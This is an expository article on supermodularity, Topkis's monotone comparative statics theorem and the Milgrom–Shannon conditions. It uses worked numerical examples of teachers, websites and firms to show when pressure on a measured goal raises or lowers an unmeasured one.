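# Supermodularity and monotone comparative statics as a test of whether measured and unmeasured goals are complements

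## What does it mean for a measured goal and an unmeasured one to be complements?

A function of two or more variables is supermodular, roughly, when increasing one variable raises the gain from increasing the others. Economists use this property to make precise the idea that two things go well together. They have also built on it a set of theorems, known as monotone comparative statics, about when a decision-maker's best choices all move in the same direction as circumstances change.

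The theorems bear on a common problem with incentives, which is that someone chooses an outcome but the reward depends on only part of it. A school district pays its teachers according to test scores, but parents also care whether their children come home curious. A website ranks its articles by clicks, but readers also care whether the articles are true. The optimizer is whoever or whatever chooses the outcome, such as a worker, a firm or an AI system. The measured objective, or proxy, is the quantity that earns the optimizer its reward, and is denoted by m. An unmeasured attribute, denoted by a, is something people care about that earns the optimizer nothing.

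If the district doubles its bonus for scores, m will presumably rise. The effect on a is harder to predict. Curiosity might rise along with scores, because curious children learn more, or it might fall as teachers drop whatever the test leaves out. When pursuing m lowers what people value, the result is called proxy failure. The outcome depends largely on whether m and a are complements, a term that needs a definition.

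### Edgeworth's idea and a table of four payoffs

*Games of Strategic Complementarities* (Vives, 2007) traces the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 described actions whose marginal value (the extra value of doing a little more) rises with the level of the agent's other actions. In standard price theory, by contrast, two goods or inputs are complements if a rise in the price of one lowers the use of the other. Edgeworth's definition uses payoffs instead of prices, which is why *Complementarities and Systems* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1994) adopts it to study how Japanese firms are organized, and why it can apply to a child's curiosity, which has no price.

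Suppose a tutor can drill a pupil in exam technique, have the pupil read whole books, or do both. The payoffs, invented for the purpose, are these:

| | No reading | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| No drill | 0 | 2 |
| Drill | 3 | 6 (or, in another version, 4) |

Suppose reading alone is worth 2 to a pupil and drill alone is worth 3. If both together are worth 6, reading adds 6 − 3 = 3 for a pupil who gets drill. Drill has raised the gain from reading, so the two are complements, perhaps because a pupil with a larger vocabulary gets more out of exam technique. If both together are worth only 4, reading adds 1 on top of drill instead of 2, and the two are substitutes, perhaps because the books teach words that the drill would have taught anyway. If both together are worth exactly 5, neither activity affects the value of the other, and the payoff is additively separable, meaning it is a sum of one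 term for drill and one for reading.

A quicker check is to add along the diagonals. If doing both is worth 6, then both plus neither gives 6 + 0, which exceeds 3 + 2. If doing both is worth 4, the sum is 4 + 0, which is less than 3 + 2. The relation is also symmetric, as Milgrom and Roberts point out. When doing both is worth 6, drill adds 3 by itself and 6 − 2 = 4 after reading, the same increase of 1 that drill gives to reading.

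Two activities are complements if doing one raises the gain from the other, whether or not that gain is ever positive. The best plan can therefore include only one of two complements, or both of two substitutes. When the payoff from doing both is 4, drill and reading are substitutes, yet doing both is still the best of the four options. Now return to the case where they are complements, and suppose reading takes effort that lowers the tutor's payoff by 4. The payoffs become 0 for neither, 3 for drill alone, −2 for reading alone and 2 for both. The diagonal sums still favor complements by 1, because the effort of reading is the same with or without drill and cancels out of the comparison, but the tutor's best plan is now drill alone.

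Suppose doing neither activity yields 0, doing either one alone yields −1, and doing both yields 1. An optimizer that starts with neither and tries one change at a time will stay there, because each change alone makes things worse, even though making both would raise the total. Milgrom and Roberts use this pattern to explain why firms outside Japan that copied a single Japanese practice so often had poor results.

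### Joins, meets and supermodularity

Test scores and curiosity come in many levels, so a two-by-two table is too small to show them. We can write an outcome as a pair (m, a). Neither of the points (3, 1) and (2, 5) is higher than the other, because the first has more m and the second has more a. Their join takes the larger value in each coordinate, which gives (3, 5), and their meet takes the smaller value, which gives (2, 1). In the tutor's table, the join of "drill only" and "reading only" is "both", and the meet is "neither".

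A lattice is an ordered set in which every pair of elements has a join and a meet. The plane of (m, a) pairs is a lattice. The elements need not be numbers, so the bundles of practices that a firm might adopt also form a lattice if a bundle ranks above every smaller bundle it contains. The join of two bundles is their union, and the meet is their overlap.

A sublattice is a subset that contains the joins and meets of its own points. The unit square, with both coordinates between 0 and 1, is a sublattice of the plane. *Lecture Notes on Supermodular Games* (Yildiz, 2010) shows that the pairs whose coordinates add up to at most 1 do not form a sublattice. That set contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their join, (1, 1). When the feasible set, meaning the combinations of m and a that the optimizer can reach, is a sublattice, raising one variable never stops the optimizer from raising the other.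 The feasible set is not a sublattice for a tutor who must split ten hours a week between drill and reading, because each extra hour of drill takes an hour from reading.

Now the main definition. A function f on a lattice is supermodular if, for any two points x and y,

f(x ∨ y) + f(x ∧ y) ≥ f(x) + f(y),

where x ∨ y is the join and x ∧ y the meet. If the inequality runs the other way for every pair, f is submodular. The condition is the diagonal comparison again, except that it must hold for every pair of points.

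The function f(m, a) = 3m + 2a + ma reproduces the tutor's table when m and a are each 0 or 1, including the 6 in the corner. Its values at (3, 1) and (2, 5) are 14 and 26, which sum to 40. Its values at their join (3, 5) and meet (2, 1) are 34 and 10, which sum to 44, so the inequality holds with 4 to spare. Changing + ma to − ma makes the function submodular. The corner of the table becomes 4, and the values at the join and meet sum to 10, compared with 14 for the original pair.

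If one of the two points is at least as high as the other in both coordinates, the join and meet are simply the two points themselves and the condition holds trivially. Only pairs that trade m against a put it to work. Yildiz uses this to rewrite the definition. Let x have the higher m and y the higher a, and call the levels m₁ < m₂ and a₁ < a₂. Then x = (m₂, a₁), y = (m₁, a₂), the join is (m₂, a₂) and the meet is (m₁, a₁). Rearranging the inequality gives

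f(m₂, a₂) − f(m₂, a₁) ≥ f(m₁, a₂) − f(m₁, a₁).

This condition is called increasing differences. It means the gain from raising a is at least as large when m is high as when m is low. In the example, raising a from 1 to 5 adds 20 when m is 3 and 16 when m is 2. For two numerical variables, supermodularity and increasing differences are the same condition, and both are ways of stating Edgeworth's idea.

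### The cross-partial test

Checking every pair of points would be tedious. For smooth functions there is a shortcut, which Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, state as Topkis's characterization theorem, after the operations researcher Donald Topkis. A twice continuously differentiable function on a rectangular region is supermodular exactly when its cross-partial derivatives are nowhere negative:

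∂²f/∂m∂a ≥ 0.

The cross-partial measures how fast the marginal value of a changes as m grows. For two variables the proof is short. The surplus of join and meet over the original pair equals the integral of the cross-partial over the rectangle between them:

f(m₂, a₂) + f(m₁, a₁) − f(m₂, a₁) − f(m₁, a₂) = ∬ (∂²f/∂m∂a) da dm.

If the cross-partial is nowhere negative, neither is the integral. If the cross-partial is negative at some point, then by continuity it is negative on a small rectangle around that point, and the inequality fails for that rectangle. For f = 3m + 2a + ma the cross-partial is 1 everywhere, so its integral over the rectangle from (2, 1) to (3, 5) equals the rectangle's area, 4, which is the surplus found above.

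The theorem does not restrict the second derivative of f in m alone or in a alone, so two activities can be complements whether or not either has diminishing returns by itself. For instance, subtracting 5m² from the example gives m steeply diminishing returns but leaves the cross-partial at 1.

Milgrom and Roberts list several common payoff shapes. A payoff that penalizes mismatch, such as −(m − a)², is supermodular, with a cross-partial of 2. Starting from (0, 0), raising either variable alone to 1 lowers the payoff by 1, and raising both to 1 leaves it unchanged. A payoff that depends on the total m + a is supermodular if returns to the total are increasing and submodular if they are diminishing. With √(m + a), 9 units of m alone give 3 and 16 units of a alone give 4, but the two together give only 5.

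The sign of the cross-partial can also change as m rises. Let f(m, a) = 3ma − m²a, for m between 0 and 3. Its cross-partial is 3 − 2m, which is positive below m = 1.5 and negative above. The gain from raising a from 0 to 1 is 0 when m is 0, 2 when m is 1, 2 when m is 2, and 0 when m is 3. Anyone who examined only values of m from 0 to 1 would correctly find that the goals are complements there, but would miss the reversal. This matters when someone intends to push a measured goal a long way, because evidence from mild pressure covers only the low end of the range.

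Economists were slow to agree on what "complement" means. *Complementarity and Demand Theory*, a history covering the 1920s to the 1940s, describes complementarity as one of the most debated concepts in 1930s demand analysis.

*Complementarity and Demand Theory* recalls that one question in that debate was whether y must be a substitute for x if x is a substitute for y. On Edgeworth's definition, it must. The optimization theory was developed later, in unpublished work by Topkis, starting in 1968, and Arthur Veinott. The first published results appeared in 1978, in Topkis's *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice*, and his book *Supermodularity and Complementarity* (1998) brought the theory together. In economics, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) used a method of this kind in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* to model why factories were changing their technology and organization. The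 method requires neither differentiability nor convexity.

### Which way is up, and how many attributes there are

Whether two goals are complements depends on which direction counts as "more" of each. The function 3m + 2a − ma is submodular, so m and a are substitutes. If we let b = −a, so that a high b means little of the attribute, the function becomes 3m − 2b + mb. Its cross-partial is +1, and the substitutes become complements. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, describe the same trick for two firms that compete on quantity. They add that if a researcher may choose how to order the strategies after seeing how a game comes out, most games count as games of complementarities, which is of little practical use. The direction of a therefore has to be fixed beforehand, and here a higher a always means more of what people want.

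People usually care about several unmeasured attributes at once. A function of many numerical variables is supermodular exactly when it is supermodular in each pair of them, whatever the fixed levels of the rest. With m and four attributes that makes ten pairs, six of which do not involve m at all. Those six are easy to forget, and they matter. Suppose a district makes test preparation compulsory, and a school then decides whether to insist on quiet classrooms and whether to hold open discussions. Its payoffs, apart from the reward for scores, are:

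| | Neither | Quiet only | Discussion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test preparation | 0 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Test preparation | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Test preparation raises the gain from quiet from −1 to 3 and the gain from discussion from 1 to 2, so both are complements to preparation. But quiet and discussion are substitutes. The school's best choice is discussion only before the change and quiet only afterwards, so it drops discussion even though test preparation raised the gain from it. Relabelling cannot make every pair complements, because reversing the order of any one of the three variables still leaves at least one pair of substitutes.

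### The optimizer's objective and people's

Nothing so far has fixed whose payoff f is, and there are two candidates. Write U(m, a) for the value people place on the outcome, and F(m, a; t) for the optimizer's own objective, costs included. The parameter t is the pressure: the weight on the measured objective, or how hard the optimizer pursues it. A simple form is

F(m, a; t) = t·m − C(m, a),

where C is what it costs the optimizer to produce m and a together.

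Increasing differences can hold between a choice and a parameter as well as between two choices. Raising m from 2 to 5 adds 3 to the reward when the pressure t is 1 and 12 when t is 4, so higher pressure makes a higher m more attractive. Pressure does not affect a directly, because a does not appear in t·m. It can affect a only by changing m, which may change the marginal cost of a. In this form the cross-partial of F is the negative of the cross-partial of C, so m and a are complements in F exactly when raising m lowers the marginal cost of a or leaves it unchanged.

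The cross-partial of U can be quite different from that of F. Readers may care more about an article's accuracy the more people read it, which makes clicks and accuracy complements in U, while the website finds fact-checking no cheaper for a popular article than for an obscure one. The optimizer acts on F. If F is supermodular in m and a, and the feasible set is a sublattice that does not change with t, then by Topkis's theorem more pressure on m does not lower the optimizer's best choice of a.

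## What does Topkis's theorem say, and why does it hold?

When pressure on a measured goal rises, the optimizer never responds by choosing less of that goal, whether or not the goal has any complements. With the payoff t·m − C(m, a), let (m, a) be a best choice at pressure t, and let (m′, a′) be a best choice at a higher pressure t′. Each is at least as good as the other at its own level of pressure:

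t·m − C(m, a) ≥ t·m′ − C(m′, a′)

t′·m′ − C(m′, a′) ≥ t′·m − C(m, a)

Adding the two lines cancels the costs and leaves (t′ − t)(m′ − m) ≥ 0. Since t′ is larger than t, m′ cannot be smaller than m. Sarver (2023), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, gives the example of a firm that takes its selling price as given. Whatever its technology, the firm produces at least as much after the price rises.

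The cancellation also removes a, so we learn nothing about the unmeasured attribute from this argument. Topkis's theorem adds conditions under which a must rise with m.

### The statement

Let x stand for everything the optimizer chooses, which may be the pair (m, a) or a longer list. In the form that Sarver uses, the theorem is:

*If the set of available choices is a lattice, F is supermodular in x at each level of t, and F has increasing differences between x and t, then the set of best choices rises with t in the strong set order.*

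The set of choices open to the tutor with ten hours a week fails the lattice condition, but a choice among whole numbers, or between hiring and not hiring, can satisfy it.

The condition on t holds automatically when t enters only through a reward t·m, because a higher choice, one with at least as much of everything, has at least as much m, and each extra unit of m earns t. The parameter can also be a list; for example, a district might raise both the size of its bonus and the frequency of its tests. How those two interact doesn't matter, because the teacher chooses neither.

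Topkis's original paper, *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice*, also allowed the set of available choices to change with the parameter. Minimizing a submodular function is the same as maximizing its negative, which is supermodular. *Monotone Comparative Statics* (Milgrom and Shannon, 1994) later gave weaker conditions that depend only on how the optimizer ranks its options.

### Ties and the strong set order

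The theorem concerns sets of best choices because an optimizer can have more than one. Suppose a website either hires a fact-checker (a = 1) or does not (a = 0), and its payoff is

F = t·m − m²/2 + a·(m/2 − 1).

The fact-checker costs 1 and adds half a unit of revenue for each unit of m, perhaps because advertisers pay more to appear beside reliable articles. Without a fact-checker, the site's best m is t, which earns t²/2. With one, its best m is t + ½, which earns t²/2 + t/2 − 7/8. The site therefore hires one when t is above 1.75. At exactly 1.75 it has two best choices, (1.75, 0) and (2.25, 1).

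A set Z is above a set Y in the strong set order if, for every y in Y and every z in Z, the meet of y and z is in Y and their join is in Z. If each set has one member, this reduces to the ordinary comparison. For example, {1, 2, 3, 4} is above {0, 1, 2, 3}, but Yildiz (2024) points out in *Supermodular Games* that it is not above {−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5}. If z = 1 and y = 1.5, their meet is the smaller number, 1, which is not in Y.

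In the fact-checker example, the best choice is (1.7, 0) at t = 1.7 and (2.3, 1) at t = 1.8. At t = 1.75 there are two best choices, and the set containing them is above the best choice at 1.7 and below the one at 1.8. In general, if one set is above another and both have largest and smallest members, the higher set's largest member is at least as high as the lower set's, and the same is true of their smallest members.

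The strong set order allows some best choices at high pressure to be lower than some best choices at low pressure. Suppose the optimizer's payoff does not depend on a. Then every level of a is among its best choices at every t, so the sets of best choices satisfy the order. Yet the optimizer could pick a high a before the bonus rises and a low one after. The theorem therefore does little to rule out a fall in an attribute to which the optimizer is completely indifferent.

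### The proof

A numerical case shows the idea. Take

F = t·m + a − m²/2 − a²/2 + m·a/2,

in which m and a are complements because the cross-partial is ½. At t = 1 the best choice is (2, 2). Suppose someone claims that at t = 2 the best choice becomes (3, 1), so that a falls as m rises.

At t = 1 and m = 2, raising a from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 to the payoff. At m = 3, the same increase adds 1, because a higher m raises the gain from a. Raising t from 1 to 2 doesn't change this gain, because the reward for m does not depend on a. So at t = 2, the payoff at (3, 2) is 1 higher than at (3, 1), and the claim is false.

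The general proof follows the same path. Let x be any best choice at t and x′ any best choice at a higher t′. Then

0 ≤ F(x; t) − F(x ∧ x′; t), because x is best at t;

F(x; t) − F(x ∧ x′; t) ≤ F(x ∨ x′; t) − F(x′; t), because F is supermodular;

F(x ∨ x′; t) − F(x′; t) ≤ F(x ∨ x′; t′) − F(x′; t′), because F has increasing differences and x ∨ x′ is at least as high as x′;

F(x ∨ x′; t′) − F(x′; t′) ≤ 0, because x′ is best at t′.

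The chain starts and ends at 0, so every term equals 0. This means the meet x ∧ x′ does as well as x at the old pressure t, and the join x ∨ x′ does as well as x′ at the new pressure t′. The meet is therefore a best choice at t and the join is a best choice at t′, as the strong set order requires.

The comparisons with x and x′ are valid only if the optimizer could have chosen the meet and the join, which the lattice condition guarantees. If the available set changes with t, the meet must be available at the old pressure and the join at the new one. This holds when the available sets rise with t in the strong set order.

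Ties between best choices stop mattering when the complementarity between m and a is strict, meaning that the supermodular inequality is strict whenever one point has more m and the other more a. If m rose and a fell, the chain of inequalities in the proof would start and end at 0 with a strict inequality in the middle, which is impossible. So if m rises, a cannot fall, whichever best choices the optimizer picks.

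The proof uses supermodularity only once, at the old level of pressure, though it could use the new level instead. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, show that to compare best choices under just two regimes, it is enough that some payoff between the two has a ranking-only version of supermodularity. A payoff lies between them if any move to a higher choice that is an improvement under the low regime is also an improvement under the middle payoff, and any that is an improvement under the middle payoff is also one under the high regime.

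Suppose a district adds a prize equal to the larger of m and a to the payoff above at t = 1. The new payoff has two best choices, (3.33, 2.67) and (2.67, 3.33). It is not supermodular, because the join and meet of those two points are not best choices. But the old payoff is supermodular and the prize never shrinks when m or a rises, so both new best choices must be at least as high as the old one, (2, 2), in both m and a.

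### How this differs from calculus

Economists traditionally answered such questions with the implicit function theorem, a result about how the solution of an equation shifts when a parameter changes. For a single choice x, the condition for a best choice is that the derivative of F with respect to x equals zero. Differentiating that condition gives

dx/dt = −F_xt / F_xx,

where the subscripts stand for partial derivatives. Sarver lists what this requires: a best choice exists, F is twice continuously differentiable, F is strictly concave (so that the best choice is unique), and the best choice lies in the interior of the available set. With two choices and a reward t·m, the same method gives

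da/dt = F_ma / (F_mm·F_aa − F_ma²).

The denominator is positive under strict concavity, so a rises exactly when the cross-partial at the best choice is positive.

Topkis's theorem gives only the direction of the change, not its size as calculus does, but it also covers large changes, corners and jumps. In the fact-checker example, a stays at 0 until t reaches 1.75, then jumps to 1, so it has no derivative at the only point where it changes.

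Requiring concavity can also add assumptions that are irrelevant to the answer. In Sarver's example, a monopolist's marginal cost falls. One can guarantee concave profit by assuming that the price buyers will pay falls at an increasing rate as output grows, but this is a strong assumption about demand. The monotonicity theorem shows from the cost function alone that output does not fall.

### A worked example

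The payoff used in the proof is one case of a family:

F = t·m + b·a − m²/2 − a²/2 − k·m·a.

Here b is the optimizer's own benefit from each unit of a. For example, a teacher may enjoy having curious pupils, or a website may care about its reputation. The squared terms subtract more from F with each additional unit of m or a, and k measures how much the two activities interfere with each other. The cross-partial of F is −k, so m and a are complements when k is negative and substitutes when k is positive. In Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's well-known multitask model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and k is positive.

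Setting both derivatives to zero gives m = t − k·a and a = b − k·m. Substituting one into the other gives

a = (b − k·t)/(1 − k²) and m = (t − k·b)/(1 − k²),

provided that k lies between −1 and 1, so that F has a single peak. With b = 1, the best choices are:

| | m at t = 1 | a at t = 1 | m at t = 2 | a at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = −0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| k = 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
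| k = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | 0 |

The measured goal rises in every row, as it must. The unmeasured attribute rises by 0.67 when k is −0.5, stays the same when k is 0, and falls by 0.67 when k is 0.5.

The optimizer's own concern for a, b, affects the level of a but not the direction a moves as t rises. If b is 2 instead of 1 and k is 0.5, a falls from 2 to 1.33 when t rises from 1 to 2. The drop is 0.67, the same as when b is 1, but a reaches zero at t = 4 instead of t = 2. A teacher who cares more about curiosity therefore keeps fostering it up to a higher bonus, but cuts back by the same amount at each step.

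So far pressure has acted on m alone. It can also touch a directly, for instance if the test happens to pick up some curiosity through its open-ended questions. Replace the reward t·m with t·(m + s·a), where s is the weight that a receives by accident. Then

a = (b + (s − k)·t)/(1 − k²),

which rises with t only if s exceeds k. With k = 0.5 and s = 0.2, a falls from 0.93 to 0.53 as t goes from 1 to 2. A test that captures a little of the attribute slows the decline without reversing it.

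The weight s can also be negative. Suppose higher bonuses come with tighter deadlines, which make careful work harder, so s = −0.6. Then a falls from 1.2 to 1.07, even though m and a are complements (k = −0.5). F is still supermodular in m and a, but it no longer has increasing differences between a and t, so the theorem does not apply. Using the theorem therefore requires checking what else changes when the pressure changes.

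### Turning the attribute upside down

When k is positive, F is submodular in (m, a), but reversing the order of a makes it supermodular in (m, −a). If the available set is still a lattice with this order and t acts only through t·m, the theorem shows that m and −a both rise with t, so a falls. Reversing the order is only a device for the proof, and people still prefer a higher a.

With two choices, then, the theorem implies that a does not fall if the choices are complements in F and does not rise if they are substitutes. If F is additively separable, both results apply, so a does not change, apart from ties.

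A cross-partial that changes sign escapes both results. Suppose the payoff is

F = t·m − 5m² + (3m − m²)·a − a²/2.

The interaction between m and a is the earlier one that turns from complementary to substitutive at m = 1.5. The optimizer's best a is 3m − m². As pressure grows, the best choices are:

| t | 0 | 8 | 15 | 22 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| a | 0 | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 0 |

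The attribute rises under mild pressure and falls back to nothing under strong pressure.

Relabelling also fails when pressure favors both activities directly and they are substitutes. Sarver gives the payoff

f = 3t·x + (2 + t)·y − (x + y)² − x² − y².

Each unit increase in t raises the return to x by 3 and the return to y by 1, yet the best y falls as t rises from 0.4 to 4. At t = 1 the best choice is 0.5 of each, and at t = 2 it is 1.33 of x and 0.33 of y. Replacing y with −y would make the two choices complements, but a higher t would then lower the return to −y, so the theorem's condition on t would fail instead.

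To explain the result, Sarver imagines two managers who share the goal of maximizing profit. One sets x, the other sets y, and each responds to what the other did last period. When t rises from 1 to 2, both expand, and y goes from 0.5 to 0.75. The manager of y then sees how much x has grown and cuts back to 0.375. After a few more corrections, y settles at 0.33. If the activities had been complements, each increase would have encouraged the next, and no corrections would have been needed.

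### A third variable

In the earlier table, compulsory test preparation made a school give up open discussion for quiet classrooms because the two were substitutes. Amir and Rietzke split the effect of a parameter into a direct part, which is how each choice would respond if the others stayed fixed, and an indirect part, which comes from the choices responding to one another. Supermodularity ensures that both parts push in the same direction, but they may not if even one pair among three variables are substitutes.

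Suppose a school chooses effort on test scores (m), effort on curiosity (a) and the amount of homework (x). Its payoff is

F = t·m + b·a + c·x − (m² + a² + x²)/2 + 0.2·m·a + 0.6·m·x − 0.5·a·x.

Scores and curiosity are direct complements, with an interaction of 0.2. Homework helps with scores, and it gets in the way of curiosity.

If the amount of homework is fixed, each unit of t raises m by 1.04 and a by 0.21. If the school can also adjust homework, each unit of t raises m by 1.60 and x by 1.06. The extra m adds 0.2 × 1.60 = 0.32 to a, and the extra homework subtracts 0.5 × 1.06 = 0.53. So a falls by 0.21 instead of rising, even though the direct link between scores and curiosity is the same in both cases.

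If the school reviews its homework policy only once a year, curiosity could rise in the months after a bonus increase and then fall below where it started. Someone who studied only the first few months would get the direction of the overall effect wrong.

We can reach the same answer by letting the school choose the best x for each m and a, then treating the payoff as a function of m and a alone. The best x is c + 0.6m − 0.5a, and it contributes x²/2 to the payoff. The cross-partial of that contribution is 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.3, and adding the direct cross-partial of 0.2 gives −0.1. Scores and curiosity are therefore substitutes once the school sets homework optimally, and the two-variable version of the theorem correctly shows that a falls.

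This step, maximizing out a variable, never creates such a problem when every pair of variables is a pair of complements. Suppose F is supermodular in (m, a, x) and x can take any value in a fixed range. Let G(m, a) be the payoff after choosing the best x. For two points u and v in the (m, a) plane, let p and q be the best values of x. Then

G(u) + G(v) = F(u, p) + F(v, q) ≤ F(u ∨ v, p ∨ q) + F(u ∧ v, p ∧ q) ≤ G(u ∨ v) + G(u ∧ v).

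The first inequality follows from the supermodularity of F, and the second holds because G is the maximum of F over x at each point. So G is supermodular too.

An analyst can therefore safely leave a variable out of the model if it is a complement to both m and a, or a substitute for both, since reversing the sign of a substitute makes it a complement. In the school's case, if homework had helped curiosity at a rate of 0.5 instead of harming it, a would have risen by 2.17 per unit of t. The omission can mislead when the variable helps one goal and hurts the other, as homework does. To rule this out, the analyst has to know what else the optimizer adjusts when the pressure rises.

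### When optimizers compete

Many optimizers respond to one another as well as to their own incentives. For example, two websites may compete for the same readers, or two schools for the same families. Such a situation is a supermodular game if each player's payoff is supermodular in its own choices and has increasing differences between its own choices and everyone else's, and if some technical conditions on continuity and the available sets hold. Roughly, when one player does more, the others gain more from doing more.

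Milgrom and Roberts show that an arms race fits the definition when a country's advantage depends on the gap between its arsenal and its rival's, with diminishing returns to a wider gap. A larger arsenal on one side then raises the value of extra weapons on the other. Price competition among firms that sell similar products often fits too. For several standard types of demand, every firm raises its price when one firm's costs rise.

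Milgrom and Roberts prove that a supermodular game has a largest and a smallest Nash equilibrium, where a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. If t has increasing differences with each player's choices, both of these equilibria rise with t. The proof uses Topkis's theorem, which shows that each player's largest best response rises with t and with the other players' choices. If t goes up when the players are at the largest equilibrium, each player wants to do at least as much as before, and any increase by one player encourages the others to do more. Choices therefore never fall during this process, and it leads to an equilibrium at least as high as the old one.

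Suppose we add a competitor to the worked example, and each unit of one website's m raises the other's return to m by 0.25. With b = 1 and k = 0.5, both sites choose m = 2t − 1 and a = 1.5 − t, for t between 0.5 and 1.5. Each unit of t now lowers a by 1, compared with 0.67 for a site on its own.

The extra loss builds up in rounds. A site that responds only to its own bonus lowers a by 0.67 per unit of t. Each site's higher m then raises its rival's return to m, so both sites raise m further and lower a by another 0.22. The next round lowers a by another 0.07, and the total fall converges to 1. Competition also amplifies increases in a, so at k = −0.5, a rises by 1 per unit of t instead of 0.67.

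When k is 0.5, the game is supermodular in m and −a, so the order on a has to be reversed. By the theorem, m then rises and a falls for both sites.

When a supermodular game has several equilibria, a rise in t need not raise all of them. Yildiz illustrates this in the 2010 lecture notes with a model of people searching for trading partners. Each person's best effort is θ·g(e), where θ is the value of finding a partner, e is the average effort of everyone else and g is an increasing function. If g(e) = 3e² − 2e³, the equilibrium efforts are 0, 0.67 and 0.83 at θ = 0.9, and 0, 0.5 and 1 at θ = 1. The largest rises and the smallest stays at zero, but the middle one falls.

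The falling middle equilibrium is unstable, however, so people would be unlikely to stay at it. If everyone is at 0.67 when θ rises to 1, each person's best response is 0.74, and effort climbs towards 1. Vives and Vravosinos show more generally that if players start from any equilibrium and keep responding to one another after t rises, they reach an equilibrium at least as high.

Multiple equilibria can still be a problem. Milgrom and Roberts describe a firm whose managers share the same payoff but decide separately. If their game has only one equilibrium, managers who adjust to one another will find the firm's best plan without coordination. If it has several, they can settle on a worse one, much like the firms that copied one Japanese practice at a time.

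Rivals can also discourage one another, for example if more articles from one site leave fewer readers for the other. If each unit of one site's m lowers the other's return to m by 0.25, then a rise in t for both sites lowers a by only 0.5 per unit of t when k is 0.5. With two sites, reversing the order of one site's choices makes the game supermodular again. But a rise in t for both sites then pushes them in opposite directions under the new order, so the theorem applies only if t rises for one site alone. In that case, the site under pressure lowers a by 0.75 per unit of t, and its rival, which competes less for clicks, raises a by 0.25. Yildiz notes that no reordering makes the game supermodular when three or more firms compete on quantity in this way.

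## Does complementarity depend on how value is scaled?

The supermodular inequality compares sums of payoffs, so payoffs must be measured in units of a fixed size. A website's profit is measured in dollars, but the value readers place on an article has no such unit. A researcher can find out which of two articles readers prefer, but must then choose numbers to represent that preference, and the choice can determine whether clicks and accuracy count as complements.

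Take m and a to be positive, and let three researchers write readers' value as m·a, as log(m·a) and as −1/(m·a). Each formula goes up exactly when the product m·a goes up, so all three rank every pair of outcomes the same way. With logarithms to base 2, the values are:

| | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | Gain from raising a when m = 1 | Gain from raising a when m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
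| m·a | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| log(m·a) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| −1/(m·a) | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If value is m·a, doubling m doubles the gain from raising a, so the two goals are complements. The logarithm of this value is log m + log a, which is additively separable, so the gain from raising a does not depend on m. If value is −1/(m·a), doubling m halves the gain from raising a, so the same two goals are substitutes.

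The general rule comes from the chain rule. If g is a strictly increasing function, the cross-partial of g(f) is

g′·f_ma + g″·f_m·f_a.

When f rises in both variables, a g that bends downward (g″ < 0) lowers the cross-partial and a g that bends upward raises it. Multiplying f by a positive number or adding a constant never changes the sign. Economists therefore call supermodularity a cardinal property, meaning that it survives only these last two kinds of change, whereas an ordinal property survives every strictly increasing transformation.

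In *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable*, Chambers and Echenique (2006) recount that Roy Allen, John Hicks, Paul Samuelson and George Stigler rejected Edgeworth's definition, arguing that at any given point one can rescale utility to make the cross-partial negative without changing any choice. Chambers and Echenique object that this argument covers only one point at a time. Supermodularity over a whole lattice does restrict how someone can rank outcomes, though not by much.

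In some problems the scale is meaningful. Chambers and Echenique give the example of Gary Becker's model of marriage, in which each couple produces a surplus that the partners can divide like money. Suppose short people have height 1, tall people have height 2, and a couple with heights m and a produces a surplus of m·a. Pairing tall with tall and short with short yields 4 + 1 = 5, while mixed pairing yields 2 + 2 = 4. If the surplus were −1/(m·a), the totals would be −1.25 and −1, so mixed pairing would yield more. Because the comparison depends on total surplus, the surplus can't be rescaled freely.

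### Conditions that use only rankings

Milgrom and Shannon looked for the part of supermodularity that survives rescaling. A function f is quasi-supermodular if, for any two points x and y,

f(x) ≥ f(x ∧ y) implies f(x ∨ y) ≥ f(y),

and the same holds with > in place of ≥ on both sides. For two goals, this means that if raising m pays when a is low, it also pays when a is high, and likewise with m and a exchanged. Only the sign of each gain matters. Every supermodular function is quasi-supermodular, because f(x ∨ y) − f(y) is then at least as large as f(x) − f(x ∧ y).

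A quasi-supermodular payoff need not be supermodular. In the version of the tutor's table where drill and reading are substitutes, the payoffs are 0 for neither, 2 for reading, 3 for drill and 4 for both. Each activity adds something with or without the other, so the payoff is quasi-supermodular. If reading also takes the tutor effort worth 1.5, the payoffs become 0, 0.5, 3 and 2.5, and reading adds 0.5 on its own but loses 0.5 after drill. The payoff is no longer quasi-supermodular, because the effort cancels out of the supermodular inequality but still turns reading's gain of 1 after drill into a loss.

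The single crossing property is the version of increasing differences that depends only on how choices are ranked. It holds if a higher choice that is at least as good as a lower one at pressure t is still at least as good at any higher pressure, and one that is strictly better at t is still strictly better. The name refers to a graph of the gain from the higher choice against t, which can cross from negative to positive but not back. Increasing differences requires that this gain never shrink as t rises, while single crossing lets it shrink from 4 to 1 but not from 4 to −1.

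Best choices depend only on how the options are ranked, so an analyst may use whichever scale makes the conditions easiest to check. Yildiz does this for a monopolist who sets a price p to maximize (p − c)·D(p, θ), where c is the cost per unit, D is the quantity sold and θ is the state of demand. Taking logarithms gives log(p − c) + log D(p, θ), which has the same best price. Only the second term depends on both p and θ, so the best price rises with θ whenever buyers become less sensitive to price, in percentage terms, as θ rises.

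### The Milgrom–Shannon theorem

Suppose an optimizer chooses x from a menu S of points in a lattice to maximize F(x, t). Milgrom and Shannon proved that the set of best choices rises in the strong set order whenever t and S both rise, if and only if F is quasi-supermodular in x and has the single crossing property in x and t. An unchanged menu counts as rising if it is a sublattice.

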